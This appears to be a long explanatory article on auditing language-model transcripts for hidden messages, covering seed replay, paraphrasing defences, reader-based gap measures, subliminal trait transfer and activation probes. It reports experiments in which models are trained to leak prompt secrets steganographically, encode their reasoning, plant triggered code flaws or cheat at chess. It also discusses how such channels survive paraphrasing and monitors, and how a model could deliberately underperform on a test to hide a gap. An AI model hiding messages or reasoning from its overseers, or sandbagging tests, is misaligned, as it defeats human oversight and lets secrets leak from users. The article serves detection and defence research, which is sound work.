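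Results against intruders who knew the seed depended heavily on the model. With Qwen3-32B, the method caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed a faster leak of 0.030 bits per token in every test of 250 answers. If those answers were about 280 tokens long, like the honest ones, the intruder could have sent roughly 2,000 bits, or 250 characters, which is enough for several passwords but far too little to steal a large model.

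Replay can also explain strange text that has nothing to do with steganography. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Within 300 tokens, their check could detect that a model was running at reduced numerical precision.

All this works only if the archive has the seeds, the complete prompts and the exact version of the model and software, and nobody has altered the logs. Without the seeds, an auditor can only check whether the tokens are plausible for the model. Karvonen and colleagues found that this check needs about 5 to 10 times as much text to detect some faults. The check can't detect a perfectly secure message, because the tokens in such a message have exactly the same distribution as the model's ordinary output.

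### When the model's own probabilities carry the message

Replay detects tampering with the choice of tokens, but not a message carried by the model's probabilities. If training has taught the model to give "day" a probability of 99% as a signal, the 0.62 drawn from the seed will select "day" on both the original server and the trusted machine. The two records will also agree when a user has asked a chatbot for an acrostic, so replay misses that message too.

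*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes a realistic case. A bank runs a downloadable model on its own computers to keep its data private, but someone has already modified the model to leak information from prompts. The researchers trained five open models to put 32-bit secrets from their prompts into natural-looking answers. Replaying these answers with the same weights would show nothing wrong.

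A clean copy of the model from before the modification would give the words in the text different probabilities. But any further training changes a model's word choices, even harmless training such as teaching it banking terms, so the mismatches alone would not show that anything was hidden. And if a model had learned to hide messages during its developer's main training, there might be no clean copy to compare it with. The auditor would then need evidence from outside the text. Anwar and colleagues, for example, look for such evidence in what a reader can do after receiving the text.

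## What does paraphrasing remove, and what does it reveal?

Paraphrasing rewords a text while keeping its meaning, so it should destroy any message hidden in the wording, even if the original looks statistically normal and nobody knows where the message is. A developer can therefore paraphrase outputs to stop a hidden message before anyone reads it. An auditor with an old transcript is too late to do that, but can paraphrase a copy and check whether anything useful disappears.

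### Rewording a text before anyone reads it

As a defence, paraphrasing puts a trusted model between the writer and the reader. This model, usually a weaker one that its developers don't expect to take part in a scheme, rewords each text and passes on only the new version. That version goes to another model, or back to the writer if the text is part of the writer's own reasoning.

The four sentences of gardening advice that spelled TEST told the reader to give tomatoes full sun, stake each plant, soak the roots rather than the leaves and trim the lowest shoots. A paraphraser might turn them into:

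> Remove the bottom shoots of your tomatoes and tie each plant to a support. Choose a sunny spot, and water the soil instead of the foliage.

The first letters of the sentences now spell RC. The tips are in a different order, and four sentences have become two. These changes remove any message in those features, and rewording removes any message in the choice between words such as "leaves" and "foliage". All four tips remain, so information carried by the advice itself would survive.

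Anwar and colleagues credit this defence to Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, who tested it in 2023. Roger and Greenblatt measured how many bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text (about 1,000 characters, or 170 English words) could get past a paraphraser. A program hid a random string of bits in GPT-4's answer to a question. GPT-3.5 then reworded the answer, and a decoder that knew the hiding scheme tried to recover the bits. The researchers also had a model judge the answers, because hiding or rewording fails if it ruins the text.

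Paraphrasing worked best when GPT-3.5 also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even the best schemes the researchers had built to no more than 3 bits per kilobyte. By comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured rates for one scheme that work out to roughly 25 to 45 bits per kilobyte.

Three bits per kilobyte is very little in a short answer, though a prearranged signal needs only one bit. Agent traces can run to millions of tokens, and at that rate one million tokens (about 4,000 kilobytes) could carry 12,000 bits, or 1,500 characters.

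Real models might do worse than these schemes, which were programs that could run many steps of computation and shared a secret with the decoder. That is more help than a model writing on its own would normally have. But a future model might do better by finding a scheme that people haven't thought of.

### Training models on reworded reasoning

In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, Roger (2025) at Anthropic used paraphrasing to look for hidden reasoning in an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which might have been storing information in the wording or formatting of its chain of thought. For example, the model could record one bit by choosing a numbered list over a bulleted one, then use that bit later.

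He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword 10,000 chains of thought in which the model had solved a maths problem correctly. He then trained two copies of the base model, the version from before Claude learned to reason at length. One was trained to imitate the original reasoning and the other to imitate the paraphrases. Each copy then wrote its own reasoning in 1,500 attempts at problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. If the original wording had held useful hidden steps, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse.

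The two copies scored almost the same, with a statistical error of about 1 percentage point on each score. In the discussion below the post, Roger estimates how much hidden reasoning could still have gone undetected. If the paraphraser destroyed at least a fifth of it, hidden reasoning contributed at most five times the measured difference, or about 7 points. Chain of thought improved accuracy by more than 50 points in total, so most of the benefit must have come from reasoning that survived rewording.

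The estimate is rough and depends heavily on the measured difference. A difference of 5 points would raise the limit to 25, about half of the total benefit. Roger says a result like that on a future model would make him very concerned.

The study also tested whether the written reasoning mattered. Models trained to answer without reasoning did poorly. So did a model trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, so the reasoning provided more than extra computing time. Randomly deleting 20% of the words hurt accuracy much more than deleting 5%, but this could mean either that the deletions broke a fragile code or that a model learns badly from damaged text.

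These results make it unlikely that much of Claude's reasoning about maths was hidden in its wording. Some people had expected a lot of hidden reasoning even in models under mild pressure to be brief, because English is an inefficient way to record calculations. But the study covered only maths, and it didn't test models trained against a monitor, which would have a stronger incentive to hide their reasoning.

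A paraphraser could also replace one code with another. If it turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and vice versa, the copy trained on paraphrases could learn the reversed code and do just as well. Roger tried to prevent this by giving the paraphraser standard formatting rules and making its word choice partly random. Anwar and colleagues warn that the base model might not be able to learn the code from a limited number of examples. Both copies would then score the same without the code, even though the original model had been using hidden reasoning.

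### Running the test on an archive

An auditor with a smaller archive can skip the training and instead reword each stored chain of thought. The model that wrote it then produces a final answer from the original and another from the reworded version, and the auditor compares the accuracy of the two sets of answers.

Suppose the archive has 500 chains of thought for problems with known answers. The auditor removes the final answer from each chain and makes a paraphrase of the rest. The model then has to answer immediately from each version. If it could continue reasoning at length, it might redo the steps that the paraphrase had lost. The results, which are invented, are:

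| | Right from the paraphrase | Wrong from the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the original | 355 | 55 |
| Wrong from the original | 25 | 65 |

The model got 410 questions right from the originals and 380 from the paraphrases, so accuracy fell from 82% to 76%. The size of the error bar depends on the questions where the two versions led to different results. With b = 55, c = 25 and n = 500, the standard error of the drop is

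√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n ≈ 1.8 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, which here is 3.5 points. The drop is 6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The auditor still needs to know how much paraphrasing lowers accuracy when nothing is hidden. Suppose the same paraphraser causes a drop of 5 points, plus or minus 3.5, on 500 chains of thought from a trusted model. The suspect model lost only 1 point more, and the margin of error on that comparison is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. The suspect model's drop, which looked like a clear sign of hidden reasoning, could easily be ordinary damage from rewording.

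The model may also do worse because the text no longer looks like its own. Roger briefly tried rewording Claude's reasoning paragraph by paragraph as Claude wrote it. Asking Claude to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no rewording, cut its accuracy on MATH by 7%. An auditor who divides the paraphrases into blocks should therefore divide the originals in the same way. Rewording a text as it is written also causes a problem because each new paragraph picks up the style of the earlier paraphrases and is then paraphrased itself.

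Even a well-run accuracy test misses some hidden messages. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, removed the final answer from open models' chains of thought and had each model answer from the rest. Accuracy was about the same, within roughly 1%, whether the model read the original reasoning, a version with a random message hidden in it, or a paraphrase of that version. Without any reasoning, accuracy fell by 20 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions.

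Rewording made no difference because the hidden messages were unrelated to the questions. An accuracy test can therefore reveal steganographic reasoning, which helps the model reach its answer, but it will usually miss steganographic messaging. To find such a message, the auditor would have to test the model on a task where it is useful.

The test also requires a model that can decode any hidden content. If the developer has retired the model that wrote the archive, a different model might miss the hidden content and do as well with the paraphrase as with the original text. That result would not show that the retired model had been reasoning openly.

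### Too gentle or too rough

A paraphraser has to remove hidden information without damaging honest content. Anwar and colleagues tested two paraphrasers on summaries of loan applications. They had trained a model to plant a one-bit signal in each summary and use that signal to decide whether to accept the application. The gentle paraphraser used instructions adapted from Roger's study, while the aggressive one was told to disrupt every possible hiding place. The table shows how often the model still made the right decision after paraphrasing for four of the six kinds of signal; guessing would be right half the time.

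| Signal | Original | Gentle paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |

The gentle paraphraser removed only the last of these signals completely. It left the headings alone and often reused phrases from the original. This makes Roger's study less reassuring, because a paraphraser that leaves a code in place would also produce two equal scores. However, the researchers planted these signals, and they acknowledge that signals a model develops by itself may be messier and easier to destroy. Loan summaries may also offer more places to hide information than maths does.

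The aggressive paraphraser did better but damaged the summaries. For each kind of signal, a model compared 100 originals with their paraphrases and found that 12% to 24% of the paraphrases had lost or changed facts relevant to the decision. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount.

To measure the effect of this damage, the researchers also reworded 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal. A model that judged the applications from these summaries was right 69% of the time before the aggressive rewording and 66% after it. Its accuracy on applications that it should have rejected fell further, from 67% to 59%. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed most of this drop. The paraphraser had made many of the warning signs vaguer or left them out.

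If scores stay the same after paraphrasing, the text may have had no hidden message, or the paraphraser may have failed to remove it. A drop in scores may come from the loss of ordinary content. As with a statistical detector, an auditor can first test the paraphraser on texts with planted signals. The auditor can also paraphrase clean texts to see how much it damages them.

### A paraphraser that knows what to look for

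Signals carried by a text's content, rather than its wording, can survive paraphrasing, as Zhou and May and Anwar and colleagues both found.

Zhou and May then tried a "strategy-aware" paraphraser, which they told what kind of signal the sender was using and instructed to remove that signal while keeping the rest of the meaning. They tested it on reasoning about 198 GPQA science questions, with four to five hidden bits in each text on average. The table shows how often a receiver who knew the scheme recovered the whole message.

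| Model | After ordinary paraphrasing | After strategy-aware paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 92% | 20% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89% | 20% |

With the new paraphraser, the receiver got between 27% and 37% of the bits wrong, up from at most 2.4%. Guessing would get half wrong, so the paraphraser closed much of the channel but left part of it usable. The test covered only one kind of signal, and the paraphraser had an accurate description of it.

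An auditor usually has no such description, but could write several paraphrasing prompts, each aimed at a different suspected kind of signal. If only one of them reduced the model's accuracy, that would suggest where the hidden content was. This would not be proof, because a paraphraser instructed to remove part of the content may remove legitimate reasoning too. The auditor would need to run each prompt on clean traces as well.

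A paraphraser can also reveal hidden content. Anwar and colleagues used traces in which a model had tracked coin flips with code words, such as "Sun" for heads. They trained a small model to reword these traces, and rewarded it when a reader who didn't know the code could use the reworded trace about as well as a reader who did. They also penalised it for changing the informed reader's answer, so it could not succeed by deleting the information.

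The uninformed reader did much better with these paraphrases, and its disadvantage almost disappeared. A paraphraser without the special reward didn't have this effect. For an auditor, a translation like this would be more useful than a drop in accuracy because it might show what the hidden content was. But training this kind of paraphraser requires questions with known answers and a model that can already read the code.

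### What it costs, and who uses it

Delay is a bigger obstacle to paraphrasing everything than the price of an extra model. In October 2023, rewording GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5 would have added only about 5% to the cost. But GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4, so waiting for the paraphrase would have made each response take about 50% longer. An agent that has to wait at every step would lose a lot of time.

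Rewording also makes some answers worse, even when they contain nothing hidden. This is a particular problem for poetry, where the exact words matter, and for computer code. For example, the order of two commands might carry a signal, but the paraphraser may be unable to tell whether swapping them would break the program. The problem grows as the models that need checking become more capable than the trusted ones. Some models are also hard to use as paraphrasers. Roger chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly because it was very hard to get the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to paraphrase long texts.

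In 2026 Anthropic used paraphrasing to test new models before releasing them. Its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a repeat of Roger's experiment with 11,000 maths transcripts and a new prompt that made the paraphraser copy long passages less often. Anthropic tested the resulting models on problems from AIME 2025, a maths competition. In April it reported the same kind of test for Claude Mythos Preview, with 9,000 transcripts and an internal set of maths problems. In both cases, models trained on the original reasoning scored very similarly to those trained on the reworded version.

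Because the tests used a lot of resources, Anthropic ran both on reasoning from earlier versions of the models. It expects the final versions would give similar results, since most of the reinforcement learning was already complete and encoded reasoning would probably develop gradually. It also warns that Mythos Preview may leave out information a monitor would need, even if it isn't encoding anything. Anwar and colleagues wrote that month that no other leading AI company had publicly reported an evaluation to rule out encoded reasoning. In September, OpenAI reported its own search for encoded reasoning in GPT-6 Astra.

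If a developer paraphrases live text, it should store both the original and the paraphrase. A log that contains only paraphrases shows what the next reader saw, but an auditor can't use it to find out whether the original wording contained a hidden message.

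## Can a hidden message be detected by its effect on a reader?

A sender usually hides a message so that someone can act on it, and the reader's actions may reveal it even if the text does not. A warden who finds nothing odd in the prisoners' letters might still notice that one prisoner always knows which guard is on duty. Anwar and colleagues measure this effect by giving the same text to two readers, only one of whom can decode it, and comparing how much it helps each with a task.

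The method needs no reference distribution. It can even detect a perfectly secure message, which has the same statistics as ordinary text, because the message still has to be useful to its recipient. But the auditor must guess what the message is useful for, and needs two suitable readers.

### What a text is worth to a reader

Information theory traditionally measures how much information a text contains, whether or not anyone can extract it. By that standard, encrypting a letter need not remove any of its information. *Usable information* depends on the reader and the task. It is how much the text improves the best score that the reader can achieve:

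usable information = best score with the text − best score without it

A French cookbook therefore has no usable information for a cook who reads only English. The *receiver* is the reader who may know the code. The *sentinel* is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know it. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between what the text is worth to each of them:

gap = receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information

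Suppose both readers answer 40% of a set of questions correctly without the text. With it, the receiver gets 85% right and the sentinel 49%. The receiver's usable information is therefore 45 percentage points and the sentinel's is 9, a gap of 36 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's usable information gives a normalised gap of 36/45 = 0.8, which means the text helped the sentinel 80% less than it helped the receiver.

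In steganographic reasoning, the sender is also the receiver, so Anwar and colleagues had both the model and the sentinel answer each question with and without the model's written reasoning. Both had to answer immediately, as in the paraphrasing test. If the reasoning lowered a reader's score, the researchers set its usable information for that reader to zero, since the reader could have ignored it.

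### Experiments with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues thought current models were not good enough at steganography to test the measure on, so they planted codes themselves. In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems. The receiver read the original, while the sentinel, which was the same model, read a version partly in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The researchers also trained small models to track coin flips using code words, with "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. In a third experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a more complicated cipher while planting a flaw in a program. A secret input triggers the flaw, and the readers had to recover that input from the reasoning.

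| Text and sentinel | Receiver's gain (points) | Sentinel's gain (points) | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, half the words in cipher | 59 | 35 | 0.41 |
| Maths, every word in cipher | 59 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Coin flips, sentinel knows no code words | 52 | 4 | 0.92 |
| Coin flips, sentinel knows two of the four | 52 | 37 | 0.29 |
| Planted flaw, GPT-4.1 as sentinel | 87 | 78 | 0.10 |
| Planted flaw, GPT-5 as sentinel | 87 | 30 | 0.65 |

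The gap was close to zero when both readers could read the same text and grew as the sentinel understood less. This result is mostly a check that the formula works, particularly in the maths experiment, where the receiver never had to decode anything. The loan summaries from the paraphrasing tests allow a better comparison with other methods. For all six kinds of planted signal, the receiver outscored the sentinel by 27 to 52 points. Both paraphrasers had left two of those signals almost intact.

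The normalised gap can mislead when the receiver gains little, so an auditor should also look at the gap in percentage points. The figures for the planted flaw come from a GPT-4.1 trained on 5,000 examples of the cipher. With 6,000 examples, the normalised gap for GPT-5 rose from 0.65 to 1.00, which looks like better concealment, but the gap in points fell from 56 to 24 because the receiver recovered only 24% of the secret inputs, down from 87%.

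The measure can also help to undo a code. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a paraphraser for making coded traces readable. On the coin flips, it raised the sentinel's gain from 4 points to 48 while the receiver's stayed at 51, which cut the normalised gap from 0.93 to 0.06. Giving the sentinel more tokens for reasoning also narrowed the gap, because it more often decoded "Sun" as heads and "Moon" as tails.

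### Messages about something nobody tests

The gap between the receiver and the sentinel can appear on one task but not another, so an auditor who tests the wrong task can miss an obvious code. Anwar and colleagues inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into half of a set of maths traces, then encoded all the words in Rot13 but left the numbers unchanged. The sentinel still found the answers to the maths problems almost as often as the receiver (90.0% against 90.6%). But when the task was to say whether a trace mentioned being tested, the receiver was right 95% of the time and the sentinel 50%, no better than guessing.

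An auditor can test many tasks, chosen from the dangers they fear most, such as whether reading the trace helps a model guess a password, find a flaw in the code or predict what another agent will do next. Anwar and colleagues proved that no finite list of tasks is complete, because some possible message will be useless for every task on it. A longer list is still better, since adding a task never lets more messages escape detection. Any message that escapes is useless for all the tested tasks, which is somewhat reassuring if the list covers the worst dangers.

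The test must also give the receiver whatever else it needs to use the message. "Same place as last time" is useless to a reader who doesn't know where last time was. If the auditor leaves that fact out, neither reader gains anything and the gap is zero, even though the message would have been useful in the original setting. This is a particular problem with agents, which may have relied on files or websites that have since changed. The method also misses a message whose effects appear only after the test ends.

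### Finding a sentinel of equal skill

A gap between two readers can appear even when nothing is hidden, if one reader is better than the other. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the text contains that answer plus random noise. A sensible reader, who guesses 1 whenever the number is above one half, is right about 69% of the time, which is 19 points more than the 50% scored by a reader who always guesses 1.

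This seems to have happened in their own experiments. GPT-5 recovered far fewer of the secret inputs than GPT-4.1, a less advanced model. Many of GPT-5's responses were empty, and the researchers suspect that its safety training discouraged it from handling text that looked like cipher. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so it widens the gap just as an inability to decode would. One of the loan results had a similar problem. The sentinel did badly on summaries that used capital or small letters in the headings as a signal, partly because their style was unfamiliar. When it first rewrote them in its own style, its score rose from 48% to 65%, so about a third of the original 52-point gap had nothing to do with the signal.

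A weak sentinel can also make the gap too small. On unencoded maths traces, a smaller Qwen model went from 15% to 93%, a gain of 78 points, because it had so much room to improve. The larger model gained only 59 points, so the gap was −19 points. That could cancel out the positive gap from a real code of moderate strength.

The sentinel most closely matched to the receiver may also share its code. An ordinary GPT-4.1 recovered most of the secret inputs without training on the cipher, perhaps because it processes text so similarly to the version trained on it. In another experiment, a model learned to describe Welsh loan applicants in a positive tone and English ones in a negative tone. The original model could predict the decision from the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap. Tone that any capable model can read isn't steganographic under the definition, but a bank would still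 want to know about it.

Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels of different ability. If the gap persists even with very capable sentinels, it is less likely to be due to their lack of skill. An auditor can also start by testing the receiver and the sentinel on ordinary texts from another source. If the receiver gains 10 points more than the sentinel from those texts, only about 26 points of the 36-point gap in the earlier example count as evidence of a hidden message.

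Even a gap that survives these checks does not show intent. A model that has gradually come to call its graders "watchers" may understand its own notes better than an outsider does, without having tried to hide anything. A receiver that recognises the test could also deliberately do badly on it, which would hide the gap.

### When the receiver has been retired

To measure the full gap between what a text conveys to its intended receiver and what it conveys openly, an auditor has to run the receiver with and without the text. This is impossible if the developer has deleted the model that read the messages. The auditor can still run a present-day sentinel, a model without the code, on the stored text to measure how much the text conveys openly, but that result alone doesn't show how much a reader with the code could have gained.

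The log may contain some of the missing scores. Suppose it shows that the retired model solved 85% of its tasks after reading another agent's notes, and a sentinel given the same notes solves 49%. The auditor also needs the retired model's score without the notes. If the log shows that it solved 40% of similar tasks alone, the estimate is the same 36-point gap as before. But the tasks done with notes weren't chosen at random. Agents may have asked for notes only when they were stuck, in which case 40% is too high a baseline and the notes helped more than the estimate suggests.

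If a model related to the retired one is still available, it could stand in as the receiver. If the notes help it much more than they help unrelated models of equal skill, the difference is worth investigating. If they don't, that is little evidence against a hidden message, because the retired model may have learned the code in training that the related model never had.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

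A text can also affect a model by serving as training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a "student" model can pick up a trait by training on the output of a "teacher" model, even when that output seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves an animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They train a student model, which never sees the instruction about the animal, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, then ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" In one of the paper's tests, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50% after training on numbers from a teacher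 told that it loved wolves.

Later experiments transferred traits other than a preference for an animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher tamper with a computer chess game to cheat, then had it continue number sequences. Students trained on those sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Students of teachers that didn't cheat showed no increase. Another teacher answered in French whenever the prompt included a female name. Its students answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names, though their training data contained neither names nor French.

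In both of these experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain much more information than the numbers it wrote. Text archives usually lack those probabilities. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the French experiment using only the written numbers, they needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17%. But plain text was enough to transfer skill at counting letters. A student's accuracy rose from 27% to 60% after it trained on 11,000 answers that a teacher good at counting had written to unrelated questions.

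In subliminal learning, the teacher is told to continue some numbers and need not intend to send a message. The student acquires its trait through changes to its weights during training, not by decoding the numbers with a key, so an auditor who only showed it the numbers in a prompt could miss the effect. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which putting the number 087 in a prompt could make a model favour owls. To apply the idea of a gap here, an auditor would have to compare students after training, and would still have to guess which trait to ask about.

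### Looking for the signal in the data

A filter that searches for mentions of owls or wolves will find none in a list of numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, warn that standard audits of training data would not catch the signal. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini study examples of the numbers and propose instructions that might have produced them. It never named the animal in 20 runs, and one suggestion was that the teacher was "a strict numeric puzzle solver". It was not asked directly about animals, so this doesn't prove that no model could have guessed the animal.

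Hu and colleagues succeeded with a method called SALVE, which searches for the instruction that makes the data most probable. If the teacher was told to love cats, its numbers should be slightly more probable under that instruction than under any other. The search has three steps:

1. Start with a block of adjustable numbers in place of the model's written instructions, and tune it until the model assigns the data a high probability.
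2. Ask the model to repeat its instructions, so that it puts the tuned block into words.
3. Build up the wording one sentence at a time, keeping the versions under which the data are most probable.

SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also found the trait in data that barely changed the student models trained on it. Some of those students did pick up the trait when the researchers changed the training method, so data may affect one student even if it doesn't affect another.

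However, these researchers had built their data sets to contain a trait, and the recovered instructions sometimes include invented details. One instruction correctly described a tendency to flatter users but also mentioned being "very judgmental about carbs". On randomly chosen data, SALVE almost always returned generic instructions, which suggests that it doesn't invent a trait every time.

Counting how often each number appears might sometimes help detect a hidden message. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher model's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In the small Pythia models, these still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. Some numbers must therefore have been more common than usual, and an auditor with clean output from the same model could in principle notice.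 The auditor couldn't tell from the counts alone which trait the numbers carried. In another family of models, OLMo, the random numbers produced only 5% to 36% of the effect, and earlier work on larger models found that shuffling the numbers sharply reduced the effect.

### Why the student's origin matters

Subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student come from the same base model. The theory in the original work explains why, and a simplified version is short. Suppose giving the teacher its trait changed the shared starting weights by a small amount d. On some input, this changes the teacher's outputs by approximately J × d, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. The student starts from the same weights and takes a small training step of size η to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. For squared error, the step is

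η × Jᵀ × J × d

and its overlap with d is η × |J × d|², which cannot be negative. Whatever the input is about, the student moves towards the teacher's weights or, at worst, not away from them. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so this guarantee disappears.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a small demonstration. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits, but some extra outputs are left untrained. A student network with the same starting weights then learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student picks up some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits without seeing any.

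The original experiments with language models found no transfer between different base models, and Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with letter counting. Tang and colleagues compared students with control students trained on numbers from models without the trait, and found that a shared origin makes a large difference but is not necessary.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
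|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

These were small models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general command of language. Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained the whole model and largely vanished when the student's general instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained a whole model, but only in one small Pythia model.

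### Reusing an archive as training data

Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, and an archive of past answers is a convenient source. If the older model had an unwanted trait, such as a tendency to cheat, the new model could pick it up even after developers remove every transcript that shows cheating. The risk is greater if both models were built from the same base model. An archive should therefore record which base model each transcript came from, so that a developer worried about a trait can train a model built from a different one.

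This precaution doesn't cover everything. Hu and colleagues used a technique that selects training examples by how well they agree with a secret instruction. From about 740,000 existing pairs of answers, each marked with the preferred one, they chose 25,000 that favoured flattery or malice. Training on the selection strengthened the trait in unrelated models as well as in the model that made the selection. This is closer to steganography because someone chose the examples for a hidden purpose, though nobody altered their wording.

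It isn't clear how often any of this happens in practice. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established that subliminal transfer matters in commercial training, where datasets are far larger and more varied than in their experiments. A developer can check a particular archive by training one copy of a model on it and another on comparable text from a trusted source, then comparing how the two behave. This test, like the steganographic gap, reveals only the traits that someone thinks to test.

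## Can a model's internal activity show what a stored text conceals?

An auditor who still has the model that wrote a text can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computed while writing. A transcript does not contain these numbers, but the auditor can often recompute them.

### Recomputing activations from a log

A language model's activations at any point in a text depend only on its weights and the tokens up to that point. Randomness enters only when the software picks the next token, and the log records that token. The auditor can therefore run the stored tokens through the model in a single pass, as in the replay check described earlier, and save the activations along with the probabilities. These activations match those computed when the model generated the text, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

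In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) studied simulated conversations between AI agents. They published the conversations but not the roughly 120 gigabytes of activations, which anyone can regenerate with their script. They used one compressed format of the model's weights to write the messages and another to extract the activations.

To reproduce the original activations, the auditor needs the exact tokens, including those that users never saw. A copy of the text as it appeared on screen usually lacks the system prompt and the markers between turns, and it may lack the chain of thought. The same sentence can often be split into tokens in more than one way. Missing tokens or a different split will change the activations that follow. Running the model on a summary would only show how it processes the summary. A later version of the model has different weights, so its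 activations show how the later version processes the old text. They may reveal something that any capable model would detect, but probably not a private convention that only the old model had learned.

Recomputing a model's activations from a stored text cannot recover anything missing from both the tokens and the weights. If the same model wrote two logs that match token for token, the recomputed activations will match too. So if the model had different unstated reasons for giving the same answer in each, something outside the logs must have differed, such as an instruction they left out.

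### Probes for a hidden secret

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input, whereas the classifiers described earlier used features of the text. At one layer of the model, the activations for a token are a list of numbers h₁, h₂ and so on, often several thousand of them. The probe learns a weight w for each number and computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where b is a constant. It then turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means about 88%. A probe this simple can do little reasoning of its own. If it succeeds, the information was probably already in the activations in an accessible form.

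Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, used probes to detect models that leak secrets. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, to take a four-letter secret from the prompt and hide it in an ordinary-looking answer, a kind of leak that replay misses.

The researchers measured how much more easily a probe could find the secret in the modified model's activations than in the original's. Finding it in the modified model alone would prove little, since any model that has read the prompt may represent the secret somewhere. They generated 1,000 answers, each with a different secret, using prompts unlike those in the fine-tuning data, and took activations from four evenly spaced layers.

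In one test, the researchers used knowledge of the hiding scheme to train 32 probes for each layer, one for each hidden bit. In most cases, the probes' accuracy was similar for the modified and original models through the middle layers and then diverged sharply. At the final layer, the probes were right 95% to 100% of the time for the modified models and about 60% of the time for the originals.

In the other test, the researchers built the detector without using knowledge of the scheme. They trained a probe to predict a numerical representation of the secret from the activations at all 32 positions in the answer. They scored each prediction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the prediction points in exactly the right direction and 0 when it is unrelated. For one version of Llama, the score rose from 0.18 in the original model to 0.51 in the modified one. The difference was less clear for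 Ministral when the researchers had retrained all its weights.

The researchers also scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the answer. The probes for individual bits then gave a clear signal in only three of eight cases, but the probes for the secret itself still worked for every model except the fully retrained Ministral. So a model's activations can reveal a leak even when its text cannot be decoded.

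Even the detector that did not know the scheme had full access to the model, an original copy for comparison, and training examples with known secrets. To make such examples, an auditor would have to guess what kind of secret the model leaks. A positive result would show that the model had learned to leak secrets of that kind, but not which archived answers contained one. Westphal and colleagues read the activations as the models wrote, but running the same tokens through a model later should give nearly the same activations. They warn that future training methods may produce models whose leaks linear probes cannot detect.

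### Reading a ciphered chain of thought

Another method needs no labelled examples. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final layer's activations h by a fixed table of numbers U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = U × h

The *logit lens*, which nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the same table to the activations of an earlier layer. The highest-scoring token roughly indicates which word the model is representing at that layer, even if the model goes on to write something else.

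Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested this on a model with 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 85,500 examples to write its chain of thought in Rot13 and its answers in English. They then asked it 50 questions, including one that asked for the capital of the state where America's first woman in space was born. To answer this, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. In its ciphered reasoning, the model named the correct person 73.5% of the time and the correct state 83.7% of the time.

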